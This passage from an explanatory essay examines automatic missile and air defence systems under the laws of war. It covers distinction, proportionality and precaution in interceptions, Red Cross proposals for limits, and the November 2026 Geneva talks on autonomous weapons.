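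Commanders in the United States also have wide discretion over where and when to act. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* on domestic drone defence lets them act beyond a base's fence and deliberately avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". This lets a commander adapt quickly to a new kind of drone, but the protection of nearby aircraft then depends more on that commander's own rules. The published accounts of these policies do not settle who approves each shot, which is a separate matter from permission to use a weapon.

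### The laws of war applied to an interception

The laws of war apply to an interception whether a person or a computer fires. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is their main modern statement. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution also bind states as customary law. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence", so on the usual reading a defensive shot counts as an attack.

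Distinction means that a crew may fire only at military targets, such as an incoming missile, and not at a passenger airliner. This is difficult to apply when the crew is unsure what a track is. Under the protocol, forces must presume that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian if there is doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When a track near an airway gives no IFF reply, there is clearly still a lot of doubt.

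A calculation shows how much certainty the stakes might demand. Suppose a track is either a missile that would kill *H* people or an airliner carrying *C* people, and a shot is equally likely to destroy either. If *p* is the chance that it is a missile, firing saves lives on average only when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

With 150 people on the airliner and 20 lives at risk from the missile, the crew would need to be more than 88 per cent sure that the target is a missile, or more than 99 per cent sure if the missile would kill only one person. The law also requires the crew to do what they feasibly can to verify the target, even when the odds favour firing, so their legal duty is not a simple average.

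If the doubtful track might be a friendly jet with two people aboard, the same formula would have the crew fire at anything more than 9 per cent likely to be the missile. The duty of distinction would not restrain the crew much either, because it protects civilians, not allied airmen. Shooting down the Tornado in 2003 was a disaster, but it did not in itself breach that duty. A treaty that only restated the laws of war could therefore do little about friendly fire. Military rules such as the American directive address it more directly.

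Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a missile is heading for a crowded district and intercepting it would scatter wreckage over a quieter one, firing would nearly always be lawful. If the missile is heading for empty desert, intercepting it gains little, and even a small danger to people below may be excessive. The hardest case is a missile aimed at an air base beside a city, where intercepting it protects soldiers and aircraft but the wreckage may fall on civilians.

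Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers harm to a defender's own civilians. The protocol protects them separately by requiring governments to keep military targets away from crowded areas as far as feasible. But a battery with short-range interceptors may have to be near a city to defend it.

The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. An operator with eight seconds can do very little, but commanders may have hours to prepare. Iranian officials could have closed the airspace before the Ukrainian airliner took off from Tehran in 2020, and the operator's short decision time does not excuse their failure to do so. International aviation law also prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

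Forces must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This favours systems that fire unless a person vetoes the shot over fully automatic ones, since someone has to be able to notice the mistake and stop the attack. It remains disputed how many decisions the law requires when a commander enables automatic fire for an hour and the system fires 50 times. A government might argue that this was one attack, which the commander assessed once. Critics can reply that it was 50 attacks, each on a different object in a different place. The difference matters little during a short raid over empty sea, but near an airport the commander's assessment may be out of date by the second shot.

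### The case for automatic defence

Governments that rely on automatic defences can argue that requiring a person to approve every shot would sometimes leave a ship's crew or a city's residents undefended, because some missiles arrive too fast for even one review. The attacker chooses the number and speed of the missiles, and under such a rule would gain by sending faster ones, or more than the crew could approve.

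A machine may also make some decisions more reliably than a frightened crew. Officers can test a narrow rule in advance, and the computer applies it the same way throughout a long watch. On the *Vincennes*, the crew reported that an airliner was descending while the ship's computer recorded it climbing.

The United States and Russia do not think such systems need a new treaty. Jurist, a legal news site, reported that at the Geneva talks in November 2026 the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous technology. Their position has some merit, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every interception.

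But the need for speed justifies automatic fire only when an attack leaves too little time for human review. A few operators can review even a large raid of slow drones, so a government cannot justify automatic fire at a handful of them by citing the threat from supersonic missiles.

### The limits the Red Cross would set

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, would allow defensive automation within limits. In 2021 it called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. States could keep others if they restricted the types of target, the area and length of use, the scale of the attack and the situations in which forces use them. An operator would have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time. The committee has often cited missile defences on ships and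 bases as systems that already work under such restrictions.

These limits address the ways preset engagement rules go wrong. Restricting automatic fire to minutes instead of days makes a harmless aircraft far less likely to meet the rule by chance. Restricting the target to rockets on a ballistic arc excludes most aircraft, and restricting the area can keep automatic fire away from airways. These restrictions work even if the operator is tired or busy.

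The duty to supervise is less dependable than limits on target, place and duration, because a government could satisfy it on paper with an operator who has watched the system label objects correctly for hours and no longer checks. If treaty negotiators had to compromise, strict limits would probably prevent more mistakes than a promise of human supervision.

The Red Cross suggested confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Taken literally, that limit would forbid automatic fire in defence of cities, where it might save the most lives. The Red Cross offered it as one possible restriction, so a treaty could instead require governments to close the airspace and choose interception areas with fewer people below.

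### Whether air defence lowers the standard for other weapons

Bode and Watts fear that the damage spreads beyond air defence. They argue that armed forces create standards by what they do as well as what they sign. For decades, crews have supervised systems they did not fully understand and could not check in time, and governments have called this human control. If diplomats accept that description for air defence, a maker of attack drones can claim to meet the same standard by giving an operator a screen and a stop button.

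The history of the American exemption offers some support. In 2012 it covered supervised systems defending staffed installations and crewed ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The original justification was that people might die before anyone could decide. The 2023 text extended the exemption to networked defence and added a separate one for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels from materiel targets. The added exemption does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, so it can apply when only a machine is at risk and the operator has plenty of time.

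It is much harder to show that air defence caused weaker standards elsewhere. The American directive still requires senior review for most other autonomous weapons, more than 40 years after Phalanx entered service. Armies may also be automating attack drones for unrelated reasons, mainly because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The precedent argument would be stronger if a government justified an attack weapon by citing what air defence operators do.

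Defenders of missile defence have a strong argument that one can accept automatic fire at missiles and reject it against people without contradiction. A missile has nobody aboard and is already on its way to kill someone, and its speed and path are often enough to identify it. A weapon that attacks soldiers would have to recognise surrender, wounds and civilian status, none of which a radar can measure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew a similar distinction in 2020, when it judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control.

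This reply doesn't account for crewed aircraft. Patriot and Aegis can engage bombers as well as missiles, and an enemy bomber is both equipment and a lawful military target. Automatic fire at it could count as an attack on "materiel" under the American directive, even though everyone involved knows it may kill the crew. A rule against targeting people might therefore still allow automatic fire at bombers, which a rule limiting such fire to objects with nobody aboard, such as missiles, would prohibit.

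Such a rule would work better for rockets and ballistic missiles, whose paths distinguish them from aircraft, than for cruise missiles and slow drones, which are easier to confuse with a jet or a helicopter. The reply to Bode and Watts is therefore convincing for defences against rockets, but much less so for a system that fires automatically at every hostile target in the air. Requiring an operator's consent before firing at anything that might have a person aboard would remove much of this weakness. Against a salvo of cruise missiles, it would also require more operators and let some missiles through.

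### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to Jurist, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

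On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, while campaigners lamented a "watered-down mandate". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

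The decision changes nothing for air defence crews at present. The experts' working drafts from 2025 give some idea of what might follow. They described an autonomous weapon broadly as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Phalanx and Patriot in their automatic modes would fit that description, while systems that fire only with an operator's consent probably would not. Systems that fire unless an operator vetoes the shot are harder to classify, because the operator can intervene but the system does not wait for approval.

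Those drafts would have prohibited weapons that forces cannot use in line with the laws of war, and required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest, through measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. They would not have banned defensive systems as a class. Each government would judge what suits the context, so most could say that their air defences already comply. A text that set maximum periods for automatic fire, or required states to record mistaken engagements, would have more effect, but states with large missile defences would have more reason to block it.

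States that want stronger rules could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus process, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one. A member state's air defence crews might then have to follow limits on automatic fire while an American battery defending the same city would not. The cluster munitions treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing its members to fight alongside forces that still use the weapons.
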